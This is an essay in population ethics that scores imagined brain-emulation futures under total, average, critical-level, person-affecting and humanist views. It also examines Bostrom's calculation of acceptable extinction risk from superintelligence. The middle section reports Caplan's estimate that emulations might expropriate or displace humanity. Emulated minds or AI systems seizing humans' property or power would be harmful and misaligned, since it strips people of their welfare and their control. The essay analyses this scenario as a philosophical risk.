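The comparison is worse if a minority of the emulations have terrible lives. If 0.9 per cent of the emulations in the replacement world are at minus 200 units and the rest are at 2, the total is 1,456 billion, still more than three times that of the no-emulation world. That world has 72 billion tormented minds, nine for every person now alive, and no life in it is more than slightly good. It is an instance of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion, that some combination of terrible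 lives and barely good ones is better than a population in which everyone is very happy.

### An argument for accepting it

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues for it from three premises, and the test worlds fit his argument almost exactly.

His premise of benign addition is that a world becomes better if everyone already in it gains and new people with worthwhile lives join them. Moving from the no-emulation world to the retirement world meets this condition, because each existing person rises from 50 units to 60 and 8 trillion emulations come into existence with 2 each. The retirement world is therefore better, and this step does not require adding up welfare.

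Next, Huemer assumes that for a fixed population, a change is an improvement if it raises both total and average welfare and makes the distribution more equal. The average in the retirement world is about 2.06 units, so on this assumption, giving all 8,008 billion individuals 2.1 units each would be a further improvement. His last premise is transitivity: if world A is better than world B, and B is better than world C, then A is better than C. Together, his premises imply that a world in which everyone has 2.1 units is better than the no-emulation world, even though each existing person falls from 50 units to 2.1.

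Critics usually attack benign addition. Huemer defends it by asking what everyone who would exist in either world would choose out of self-interest. Existing people would choose the retirement world because they would gain 10 units, and the emulations would choose it because they would rather live at 2 units than not live. An egalitarian might object that the retirement world creates a huge gap between rich retirees and poor workers. Torbjörn Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, replies that the added people are glad to be alive and would not otherwise have existed, so they have no complaint. His reply defends creating the emulations, but it doesn't justify letting the retirees keep so much of the wealth once everyone exists.

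Other critics deny transitivity. They must then explain how to choose when every option is worse than another. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and could end up with her original option and less money.

A biological retiree could welcome the creation of the emulations and understandably resist sharing her wealth with them. But Huemer's argument is about which world is better, and her interest in staying rich is not evidence that the equal world is worse. To reject his conclusion, she has to reject one of his premises.

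### Can we trust the reaction against it?

Huemer and Tännsjö also try to explain why the conclusion seems so repugnant. One explanation is that we ask ourselves which world we would rather live in. Most people would choose 50 units over 2, but that question leaves out everyone who exists only in the larger world. Someone with an equal chance of being any individual in the retirement world would have only about one chance in a thousand of existing if the no-emulation world were chosen instead.

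People are also bad at multiplying small quantities. Huemer asks how thick a thousandth-of-an-inch sheet of paper would be after being folded in half fifty times. Most people guess less than a hundred feet, but the answer is about 18 million miles. We may similarly underestimate the total value of 8 trillion slightly good lives.

He adds that slightly good lives are hard to recognise, and that we may easily mistake a life at minus 1 for one at 2. This is a sensible reason to distrust a quick reaction against Z, but it is just as much a reason to doubt a favourable verdict on a real em world. The emulations in the retirement world are supposed to be at 2. If they were really at minus 1, that world's total would be minus 7,520 billion units, far worse than having no emulations.

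Tännsjö suggests that lives in Z might resemble the lives of ordinary people today, with ups and downs that almost cancel out. Hanson similarly compares emulations' wages with those of most people in history and adds, in a passage Caplan quotes in his Econlib review (2016), that a billion people still live near subsistence. But we can't tell from low wages how much welfare a life contains. In *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Petersen criticises Tännsjö for relying on the controversial claim that even privileged people now have lives only barely worth living. Ordinary lives give us a reason to think better of Z only if that claim is true, and in that case the 50 units assigned to existing people in the test worlds are much too high.

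In his more original argument, Tännsjö imagines ten billion blue whales, never hungry or worried, each with a lifetime total of 1,000 units of happiness. He compares them with Z, where billions upon billions of ordinary people each end up with a total of 1 unit after the usual loves, anxieties and losses. Few readers will feel certain that the whales' world is better. Tännsjö concludes that the repugnance depends on how we picture the two populations as well as on the numbers.

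Parfit partly agreed. He later wrote that Z is hard to accept because its people have lives barely worth living and because most of the good things in life have disappeared, leaving only "muzak and potatoes". He thought the conclusion would be less repugnant, though still hard to believe, if the best things survived. Hanson's emulations have absorbing work, friends and luxurious virtual surroundings, so his economy is a milder case than Z, though it becomes more like Z if competition gradually removes those things.

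Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) agree in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* that avoiding the conclusion should not dominate population ethics. The 29 signatories include people who accept the conclusion and people who do not. Their view seems right, but total utilitarians still face a difficulty that Kent describes. Many people are willing to add up welfare in everyday cases, such as the choice between one death and two, but not in extreme ones. Nobody has found an agreed line between the two kinds of case, and an em world would count as extreme under almost any.

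### Average welfare

The obvious way to avoid Z is to aggregate welfare differently. The table gives the results for total welfare and for two rival rules. Like total utilitarianism, both are impersonal, meaning that welfare counts the same no matter who has it.

| World | Total (billions of units) | Average (units) | Total with a critical level of 5 (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-emulation world | 400 | 50 | 360 |
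| Retirement world | 16,480 | 2.06 | Minus 23,560 |
| Replacement world | 16,000 | 2 | Minus 24,000 |
| Mass-scanning world | 16,480 | 2.06 | Minus 23,560 |

These figures leave out people who die at the start and have no further welfare. Counting them would slightly lower some of the results without changing which worlds rank above the no-emulation world.

An average utilitarian prefers the world with the highest average welfare. That is the no-emulation world, because adding a huge number of slightly happy emulations lowers the average from 50 to about 2. This matches the common reaction that mass-producing poor workers is no improvement. Yet everyone in the retirement world, including the people who were there already, is glad that it exists, so it is hard to say for whose sake an average utilitarian objects to it.

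Average utilitarianism can even favour adding miserable minds. Adding 1 billion emulations at minus 200 units each to the no-emulation world lowers the total to 200 billion units, an average of 22.2 across 9 billion individuals. That is more than ten times the average in the retirement world, where nobody suffers. An average utilitarian must therefore prefer creating a billion tormented minds to creating 8 trillion mildly happy ones, even though the second option also makes everyone else richer. Arrhenius calls this sort of result the sadistic conclusion.

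Averaging gives stranger results when every life is bad. If pirates held a single emulation at minus 200 units, adding a million more at minus 199 would raise the average. Parfit also objected that averaging over everyone who has ever lived would make the value of a new child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The value of copying an emulation would depend on their happiness too.

Some philosophers have tried a compromise in which each additional good life adds less value as the population grows. The total value of good lives can then approach a limit that no number of slightly happy emulations can exceed. But it would be callous to discount terrible lives in the same way, as though the millionth victim mattered less than the first. If only the value of good lives is limited, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, multiplying a good population can make it bad, which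 is an awkward result for an emulation economy that doubles every few weeks. A society with one miserable person for every million happy ones might be excellent when small and dreadful when large, even though the proportions stayed the same.

### A critical level

The other rule in the table, a critical-level view, also adds up welfare but first subtracts some positive amount *c* from each life, so the value of a world is *(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)*. With *c* = 5, an existing person with 60 units adds 55, while an emulation with 2 units subtracts 3. Eight trillion emulations subtract 24,000 billion, far more than the 440 billion that existing people add in the retirement world.

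Philosophers who hold this view can accept that the emulation's life is worth living and still deny that adding it makes the world better, because they distinguish what is good for a person from what makes the world better. Many people may think something similar about a workforce of barely contented copies.

The result depends almost entirely on the level *c*. The retirement world is better than the no-emulation world if *c* is below 2.01 and worse if it is above. Nobody knows how to measure *c*, yet a small disagreement about it can change the verdict from a great improvement to a disaster. A low level also brings back the repugnant conclusion for lives just above it, while a high level makes it bad to create people whose lives are clearly good.

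In a milder version of the critical-level view, lives between zero and the critical level have no effect on the value of the world. The emulations then add and subtract nothing, so the retirement world (440 billion units) is better than the no-emulation world (360 billion) only because existing people are richer. The replacement world has a value of zero. Huemer reports an argument by the philosopher John Broome that someone who accepts a critical level should count lives below it as making the world worse, which would rule this version out.

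The standard objection to subtracting a critical level from each life is severe. If the critical level is 5, a world containing only 100 billion emulations at minus 200 units each has a value of minus 20,500 billion, because each life counts as minus 205. A world containing only 8 trillion emulations at 2 units each has a value of minus 24,000 billion, because each life counts as minus 3. Anyone who accepts this critical level must therefore rank the world of torment above the world in which everyone has a life worth living. Huemer finds this much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion, and it is hard to disagree.

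## How person-affecting views judge an emulation future

The simplest person-affecting view scores a future by adding up what existing people gain and lose from it. If person *i* has welfare *wᵢ* in an emulation future and would have had *bᵢ* without emulations, the score is the sum of *wᵢ − bᵢ* over the 8 billion existing people. In the retirement world, each person's welfare rises from 50 units to 60, so the score is 80 billion. In the replacement world, each person's welfare falls from 50 to 0, so the score is −400 billion.

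A total utilitarian rates these two worlds within about 3 per cent of each other and prefers both to having no emulations. On the person-affecting score, the retirement world is a moderate gain and the other is a disaster. This score also takes much less information to calculate. Someone who doubts that emulations feel anything, or who counts a million copies as one life, still gives the retirement world plus 80 billion, because new emulations with good lives add nothing to the score, however many there are.

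### Why happy emulations add nothing

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973 when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Elliott Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), sets out two claims that often lie behind this slogan. One is that an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person. The other is that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. If it could, not existing would be worse for her, and it is hard to see how anything could be worse for someone who does not exist.

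Suppose an employer creates an emulated accountant whose life will contain 2 units of welfare. The second claim implies that existing is not better for her than never existing. If nobody else gains either, the first claim implies that creating her does not make the world better. The same reasoning applies to each of the 8 trillion emulations, so creating all of them does not make the world better either.

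The problem is that the argument also applies to an emulation in agony. If existence can't be better for someone than non-existence, it apparently can't be worse either, so creating a tormented mind would not make the world worse. Some philosophers accept this and ignore new people's welfare. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues against this position with a case in which Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of awful lives. If those lives don't count, she acted wrongly, which is hard to believe.

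### When the new lives are bad

Most defenders of person-affecting views therefore hold that we have a duty not to create people with bad lives, but no duty to create people with good ones. A common defence of this asymmetry is that a miserable person exists and has a complaint, whereas nobody is there to complain when we fail to create a happy one. Critics answer that a happy person, once created, also exists and has reason to be glad. The asymmetry fits most people's judgments about having children better than accepting both duties or neither, but philosophers still disagree about how to justify it.

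It also makes the verdict on an em world extremely sensitive to suffering. If 400 million of the emulations in the retirement world, or one in 20,000, have lives worth minus 200 units each, they contribute minus 80 billion units and cancel the whole gain to existing people.

Person-affecting views differ on whether happy emulations can compensate for miserable ones. On what Thornley calls very hard views, creating good lives never justifies creating bad ones. Hard views allow good new lives to compensate for bad new lives, but never for harm to existing people. Soft views allow both kinds of compensation, though they never require anyone to create the good lives.

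Suppose 0.5 per cent of the emulations in the retirement world are at minus 200 units and the rest are at 2. The miserable emulations total minus 8,000 billion units and the happy ones total 15,920 billion. On a very hard view, the good lives can't offset the bad ones, so the score falls from 80 billion to minus 7,920 billion. On a hard view, the good lives fully offset the bad ones but the surplus adds nothing, so the score stays at 80 billion.

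Very hard views are difficult to accept because they also imply that it is wrong to let the human race continue, since some of the children born next year will have terrible lives and nobody knows which. Thornley raises a different problem for hard views. He describes a case in which everyone now alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless one person endures the slight pain of scratching a finger. On a hard view, if only welfare is at stake, that person must avoid the scratch, however many wonderful lives would have followed. A hard view would likewise reject an em world that lowered each existing person's welfare by a hundredth of a unit, even if its 8 trillion emulations were ecstatic.

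### Gambling with existing people

Nobody who permits an em economy can be sure of getting the retirement world. If *p* is the probability that the replacement world follows instead, the expected person-affecting score is (1 − *p*) × 80 billion − *p* × 400 billion, which is positive only if *p* is below 80 ÷ 480, or 1 in 6. A total utilitarian would permit the em economy at any value of *p*.

Caplan suggests in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the risk would be higher than that, because emulations live through millennia in a single human year. He calculates that if each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40 per cent.

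His figure requires about a hundred generations a year, since 0.995 to the power of 100 is about 0.61. At Hanson's typical speed, only about 40 generations of 25 years each fit into a calendar year. The risk is then 18 per cent over one calendar year and 33 per cent over two, both still above 1 in 6.

The calculation also assumes that each generation poses an independent risk. But the risk may depend mostly on something fixed at the start, such as the character of the people whom employers choose to copy. If there is a 10 per cent chance that these people are ruthless enough to rob the retirees, and otherwise nobody ever does, the total risk is 10 per cent no matter how many generations pass. Caplan's own view is closer to this, since he predicts docile emulations that he thinks would pose no serious threat. The 40 per cent is what he thinks follows from Hanson's picture. He hopes the em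 era comes, although he considers it extremely unlikely.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. Hanson had called a peaceful retirement for humans "a reasonable hope", which is weaker than telling them not to worry. He added that even if humans survive the year or two of the em era, he can say little about what happens to them afterwards. That is too little for a person-affecting evaluation, because a retiree with forty years ahead of her would spend at most two of them in the em era, and nearly all of her 60 units depend on the years that follow.

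If humans survived expropriation with 20 units each, they would lose 30 units instead of 50, and the gamble would be worth taking at a risk of up to 1 in 4. But people who have lost their investments and cannot earn wages might not survive for long.

### What a much longer life would be worth

The acceptable risk is low because success brings each person only 10 more units. If success gives each existing person *W* units in total, the gamble breaks even at a risk of 1 − 50/*W*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the same reasoning to years of life. He considers artificial intelligence far beyond human ability and sets aside digital minds with moral status. He mentions uploading only as a more radical way of extending life, which his argument does not need. But the choice has the same structure, since a new technology may kill everyone alive or greatly benefit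 them.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes existing people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between a life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

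The arithmetic is correct, and the threshold doesn't depend much on the exact death rate. It stays between 97 and 98 per cent across the range Bostrom cites, from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year. But it depends heavily on whether medicine can stop ageing. If people gain only 20 years of life, the threshold is 33 per cent.

The table applies this to the test worlds, assuming that 50 units correspond to 40 years of life and that each added year is equally good.

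| Years left if all goes well | Units per existing person | Break-even risk that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 60 | 17 per cent |
| 60 | 75 | 33 per cent |
| 80 | 100 | 50 per cent |
| 1,400 | 1,750 | 97 per cent |

Few people would accept the gamble in the third row, a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom acknowledges this, and his later models give less weight to years added to an already long life. He also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount each year by 3 per cent, 40 more years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones, and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the 97 per cent threshold falls to about 44. This fits the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where, with that discount and no progress on safety, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 20 per cent and never to launch if it is 50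 per cent.

It may also be possible to wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's undiscounted model recommends waiting 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. After that, deaths from ordinary causes during any further delay outweigh the added safety. The table of delays contains one error, which does not affect the argument. For a risk that starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, it gives 14.3 years, but recalculating from the model gives about 31.

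For emulation, the answer depends on which row of the table applies. An economy that doubled every few weeks might do centuries of medical research before most of today's people grew old, which would support a high threshold. But Hanson's scenario does not guarantee this, and an em economy might devote very little of its effort to the ageing of humans, who would be a small, retired minority.

### Objections to the calculation

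In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being. Many people also care about what happens after they are gone. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an imminent apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

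Bostrom has replied to critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He has also said that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such risks are acceptable.

That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but Häggström's objection still counts against acting on it. A person-affecting view can meet part of the objection by counting people's hopes for the future as part of their welfare. Suppose ending humanity would frustrate each existing person's hopes enough to reduce her welfare by another 25 units. She would then risk losing 75 units to gain 10, and the threshold in the original gamble would fall from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 8.5. A vote would need a separate justification, because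 a sum of gains and losses leaves out whether people have agreed to them.

The sum also treats a one-in-six chance that everyone dies the same as the certainty that one person in six dies. An em economy that killed 1.33 billion people and gave everyone else 10 more units would score zero, the same as a future without emulations. When a critic pressed a similar case, Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are objections to simple addition, which a person-affecting view doesn't have to use. It could, for example, give more weight to the largest losses. The retirement world would still count as an improvement, because every existing person in it gains.

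### Whether scanning preserves the person

The mass-scanning world's score depends more on a metaphysical question than any other test world's. It is plus 80 billion if destructive scanning preserves people and minus 400 billion if it kills them.

On a psychological account of personal identity, someone survives as long as a later being continues her memories, intentions and character in the right way. A faithful emulation continues them, so on most versions of this account people survive the scan and are 10 units better off. Some versions also require the same brain to carry the memories forward, and on those versions the scan kills people.

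On a biological account, each of us is a human animal and survives only as long as that animal does. Destructive scanning kills the animal, so the emulation is a new person with a dead person's memories, and its 60 units add no more to the score than any other happy new person's would. In its favour, this account explains how each of us could once have been a foetus with no memories. But if surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, most people would say that she had gone with it, whereas the biological account implies that she stayed behind or died.

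Parfit thought this dispute matters less than it seems to. In his view, once we know all the facts about what continues and what does not, there may be no further fact about whether the emulation is the same person. He thought continuity of memory and character is what matters, whatever causes it, so being scanned would be about as good as ordinary survival even if the emulation is not the same person. Someone who agrees would value the mass-scanning world at roughly plus 80 billion, but she would have to reword the rule to cover an existing person's continuation as well as that person.

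A reader unsure which account is right can treat mass scanning as another gamble. If *q* is the probability that scanning preserves what matters, the expected score is positive only if *q* is above 5 in 6. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure that emulations are conscious, and 90 per cent sure that a conscious emulation would preserve her, is only 81 per cent sure of both, which falls short. Everyone scanned would also share the same outcome, because if one faithful scan kills a person, they all do.

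The standard is much lower for someone about to die. A man with 1 unit left, who would have 60 as an emulation, gains in expectation if his chance of survival is above 1 in 60. A person-affecting view can therefore favour offering scans to the dying while opposing scans for the whole population.

Scans of a few hundred people could also be enough to build an em economy. If 500 people undergo destructive scanning and all of them die, they lose at most 25,000 units in total, about a three-millionth of the 80 billion that everyone gains in the retirement world. Whether they survive matters enormously to them, and they should know that this is disputed before they volunteer, but it barely affects how person-affecting views judge such a world. This assumes that the copies made from their scans count as new people.

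### Two copies of one person

Suppose technicians scan Anna and start two emulations. Both remember her childhood and expect to go home to her husband. They can't both be Anna, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to say that one is Anna and the other isn't. If neither is Anna, she died because the technicians started a second emulation, and would have survived if they had started only one. Parfit thought this absurd and asked, "How could a double success be a failure?"

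In his paper on fission, Thornley uses this puzzle to argue against person-affecting views. In his example, surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Without the operation, she has 80 units. With it, she has 70 units beforehand, and each of her two successors has 100 afterward. If the successors count as new people, the operation only lowers Anna from 80 units to 70, so a hard view forbids it. But both successors will have wonderful lives and will carry on everything about her that she could reasonably care about. Forbidding the operation for Anna's sake therefore seems to have little to do with her interests.

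Thornley uses two further operations to show what is wrong with counting each successor at half weight, which seems a natural compromise. In one, Anna has 10 units beforehand, and her successors have 90 and 10. This seems better for her than 80 units without an operation, because the first successor alone would bring her to 100, and adding the second does not harm her. In the other, she again has 10 units beforehand, but her successors have 60 each. This seems better still, because their total is higher and equally divided. But at half weight it gives only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 units, so the view wrongly implies that no operation would be better.

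The remaining option is to count both successors in full, as continuations of someone who already exists. If the 8 trillion emulations all descend from a thousand people alive today, then none of them counts as a new person, and their 16,000 billion units count as benefits to their originals. The score of the replacement world rises from minus 400 billion to plus 15,600 billion. The thousand originals then resemble Nozick's utility monster, because their gains from being copied outweigh the early deaths of everyone alive.

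One reply is that psychological connections weaken with time. An emulation copied from a copy after three hundred years of work would remember little about the person who entered the scanner, so it could count as her continuation only to a slight degree. This would remove most of the 16,000 billion units if the lines of copies ran for a long time. But it would remove few of them in the first weeks, when every copy would still closely resemble its original.

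Another reply is that splitting is less troubling than creating strangers, because it benefits someone who already exists. Thornley answers that such a view could still require us to create a happy successor for one person instead of relieving someone else's suffering. In an em economy, that might mean running one more contented copy of a lawyer instead of treating another person's pain. Adding up welfare differently could avoid this, but a total utilitarian could do that too.

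A person-affecting view therefore has to either count early copies as new people, which somewhat weakens its claim to follow what existing people have reason to care about, or accept much of what it was meant to avoid. The first choice seems less strange for emulations than for Anna, because Hanson's lawyer decides about a copy much as a parent might about a child, and doesn't treat the copy's wages and pleasures as her own.

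### Choosing which emulations to create

Even if the copies are new people, someone has to decide which ones to create. Suppose an employer can fill a job with either Amy, an emulation whose life will contain 1 unit of wellbeing, or Bobby, whose life will contain 100. If the employer picks Amy, she can't complain that picking Bobby would have been better for her, because then she would not have existed. Bobby can't complain either, since he never exists. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

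Policies can raise the same problem. A law that shortened working hours would probably change which people were most profitable to copy. Emulations working long hours without such a law could not claim that it would have improved their lives, because other emulations would have existed instead.

Narrow person-affecting views permit the employer to create either Amy or Bobby, while wide views require creating Bobby because he would be better off than Amy. Thornley argues that each kind of view has serious problems.

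Against narrow views, he adds a third option, which is to create both Amy and Bobby with 10 units each. A narrow view now has three possible answers, and he finds all of them implausible:

- It can still permit creating Amy alone with 1 unit. But the employer could have given her 10 and created another person with a good life.
- It can permit creating both with 10 units. But this costs Bobby 90 units for the sake of adding one mediocre life, which even total utilitarianism forbids.
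- It can permit only Bobby with 100 units. But then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy with 1 unit, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last answer to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waiter told him there was also cherry, he switched to blueberry.

A defender of narrow views can reply that the option of cherry pie changes nothing about the apple pie, whereas the third option means that creating Amy with 1 unit leaves her worse off than she could have been. Thornley answers that creating Bobby instead does nothing for Amy, who then never exists. This is a good answer to someone who recommends the switch for Amy's sake, but it works less well against someone who thinks the employer must simply avoid treating people carelessly, and can do so by not creating Amy.

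Thornley objects to wide views by splitting the decision in two. The employer first decides whether to create Amy, and later whether to create Bobby. Each decision is optional by itself, because person-affecting views never require anyone to create a happy person when nobody else is affected. So the employer may create Amy in January and decline to create Bobby in June. This has the same result as choosing Amy over Bobby in a single decision, which a wide view forbids. The view then implies either that permissibility depends on whether the employer signed one contract or two, or that the employer must create Bobby in June because of what happened in January, though neither difference matters to Amy or Bobby.

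A defender of wide views can answer that the employer should judge the whole plan in advance. In January, when the employer could still create only Bobby, it is wrong to plan to create only Amy. By June, Amy exists and creating only Bobby is no longer possible, so declining to create Bobby is not wrong, although the earlier plan may have been. This explains why the past matters, but an employer who never thought ahead could still use two contracts to reach, without acting wrongly, a result that would have been wrong to choose in one contract.

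Some defenders would say Thornley expects too much. Ordinary morality leaves people free to have no children, but condemns them if they carelessly have an unhappy child when they could easily have waited and had a happier one. It doesn't rank every possible family. A person-affecting view of emulations could likewise give priority to existing people and require only a minimum of consideration for possible ones. That seems reasonable, but it is incomplete, because an industry that creates trillions of minds needs much more detailed guidance than a couple planning a family.

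Thornley draws a stronger conclusion, that we are required to create people with good lives when all else is equal. If he is right, the 8 trillion happy emulations count for something. But his argument does not show how much they count, so it does not show that they could outweigh the deaths in the replacement world.

### Once the emulations exist

These scores apply at the moment of choice, before any emulations exist. Once they do, the same rule has to count them as existing people. If a government switched off the em economy on its first morning, the emulations would lose 16,000 billion units. As with children, there is a very strong reason not to destroy them even though there was no duty to create them.

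The emulations would also have a claim on the retirees' wealth. Existing humans gained 80 billion units in the retirement world, which is only 0.01 units per emulation. If a tax took all of that gain and made each emulation more than 0.01 units better off, the gains would outweigh the losses. The same would be true of further taxes as long as an extra unit of wealth did more for poor workers than for rich retirees. In the extreme case, everyone might end up with 2.1 units, as in Huemer's argument for the repugnant conclusion. The original 8 billion people would then have 383 billion fewer units in total than in the no-emulation world.

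Someone who applies the rule before the emulations exist should therefore ask who will apply it afterwards. If she expects a future government to count everyone then alive, she may have to oppose an emulation economy that she would welcome if the retirees could keep their wealth. She could ask for a constitution that protects human property, but once the emulations exist, breaking it may be right under the same rule. Humans would be best protected if, as Hanson suggests, emulations depended on the same legal and financial institutions and would put their own savings at risk by robbing humans.

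She could also insist that only people born before the first emulation will ever count. But she would then be ignoring the suffering and hopes of people who plainly exist, merely because of when they began to exist. The usual person-affecting views do not allow this exclusion. Thornley distinguishes versions that give priority to people who exist now, to those who will exist whatever we choose, and to those who actually exist at some time. Emulations who are already alive when a decision is made belong to all three groups.

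Emulations who applied the rule would have reason to stop further copying. Suppose that doubling their number to 16 trillion lowered wages and left each emulation with 1.5 units of welfare instead of 2. Total welfare would rise from 16 trillion units to 24 trillion, but the emulations already running would lose 4 trillion, and under the rule the newcomers' good lives would not compensate for that loss. A government that gave priority to the living would therefore restrict copying almost as soon as the em economy began, and wages would stay well above the level that Hanson predicts.

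## How humanist values judge an emulation future

In the mass-scanning world, the last biological human has died. A species humanist regrets this however well everyone's life is going, while a humanist about goods regrets it only if goods such as love, play and art were lost too. Writers often conflate the two views because supporters of both call what they want to save "humanity".

Two imagined cases in *‘Humanity’*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, show how humanism about goods differs from species humanism. In one, a virus takes away everybody's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but nobody can make music, discover anything or follow a complicated sentence. In the other, everyone uploads, and the uploads continue science and culture after the last human body has died. For a humanist about goods, the virus has destroyed nearly everything worth keeping, while the uploading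 may have destroyed nothing of value. A species humanist sees something left to protect after the virus and considers the uploading a great loss.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality to human beings in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice". Some philosophers compare this partiality to racism or sexism. In his own description of the lecture, in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams said that their view rests on "a deep misconception" and involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe. A critic who says we overrate human beings seems to need a standpoint outside human life from which to rank humans and other creatures correctly, and Williams thought there was none. In a passage that Christopher Grau quotes, he wrote that our activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view. A humanist therefore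 has to claim only that people matter more to us, not that they matter more to the cosmos.

Williams illustrated this with visitors from outer space who are disgusting to look at but superior to us, and who would run the Earth better than we do. He thought a person could still side with humans without first proving that humans deserve it.

Emulations are a harder case than aliens. An emulated woman remembers a human childhood, jokes in a human language and may worry about her biological mother. She shares much of our form of life, although she does not age or need food. Whether she is an outsider depends on whether we owe loyalty to those who share that form of life or only to members of our species. Williams argues that we need no justification from a cosmic point of view to favour our own kind, but his argument does not settle who our own kind are.

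Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, because it matters to us that members of our own species have these things. She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Her definition does imply that humanity would have ended in both cases, but as a judgment of overall value, her conclusion would make a planet of happy emulations no better than a lifeless one. The kinship she appeals to cannot support that judgment, because kinship comes in degrees and most people would feel some for an emulation that remembered their wedding.

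The feeling may also be lopsided. Hanson observes that only about half of those who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter think they will be the person who steps out, whereas nearly everyone who imagines stepping out identifies with the person who stepped in. He suggests that we identify more easily with ancestors than with descendants, so biological people are more likely to disown emulations than emulations are to disown them. This asymmetry favours humans, because emulations can use Williams's argument too. In the retirement world they outnumber biological people a thousand to one, and if they decided that their own kind meant minds on chips, a principle that lets each kind favour itself would not protect humans.

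### A prejudice about material?

Two colleagues, one with a brain of neurons and one running on a computer, could be equally clever and equally sad about the death of the same father. If both are conscious, giving one less consideration looks like discriminating by skin colour, since what they are made of makes no difference to what they feel.

Several philosophers whom Finneron-Burns discusses think the species boundary has no such importance. Bostrom denies that it marks out anything we have reason to value, and thinks it might be very desirable for humanity to change into something else. Toby Ord wants the word "humanity" to include any new moral agents we create. Derek Shiller goes furthest, arguing that we should bring about our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds if their lives would be much better than ours.

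In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau defends Williams against Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer and answers the charge of prejudice. Grau argues that racists and sexists have offered justifications for their preferences that turned out to be bad. Most people who favour human beings have never offered a justification of that sort, so critics have no false theory to expose.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a racist could also stop giving reasons and simply say that his own race matters more to him, which would not improve his position. Savulescu complains that Williams underestimates such similarities between racism and preferring humans, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raises the same objection by asking whether partiality always needs a justification, since it departs from equality.

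A better defence treats the loyalty as limited. A mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's, but she may not ignore the stranger's child when it screams. According to the teaching notes, Williams himself thought we should care about nonhumans. Such limited partiality could justify reserving land and an income for biological people, but not indifference to an emulation in pain.

Some species humanists want the human species to survive but do not rank individuals, much as a Welsh speaker can want her language to survive without thinking that English speakers matter less. The accusation of prejudice has little force against this view, but its defenders still have to explain what would be lost if the species died out.

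### Why want humanity to go on?

Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live to an ordinary old age, but that the Earth will be destroyed a month after your death. You would lose no years of life, yet much of what you do might come to seem pointless. You might well stop working on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years, for example. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, in the specific sense that the imminent disappearance of the human race would do more than our own deaths to undermine our ability to value other things.

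Emulated successors would keep some projects worthwhile but not others. A composer might be content with emulated listeners, but a doctor looking for a cure for arthritis would have no future patients in the mass-scanning world, because nobody there would have joints. Emulations who think a thousand times faster than we do could also finish forty years of research in about two weeks. Even in the retirement world, where the species survives, a biological human scientist might therefore lose heart because her successors had already overtaken her. Scheffler's argument seems to require successors who will take up our work and have some use for it. The survival of *Homo sapiens* does not guarantee such successors and is not always necessary for them.

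Handfield also argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending it sooner, leaving our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict between the two. Cheap emulation might bring that conflict forward by centuries, because a total utilitarian would soon want to use the retirees' energy for emulations.

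Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, rejects the idea that we should keep humanity going to maximise the number of happy lives. He thinks that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to this value. He lists complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history among the things that make humanity special.

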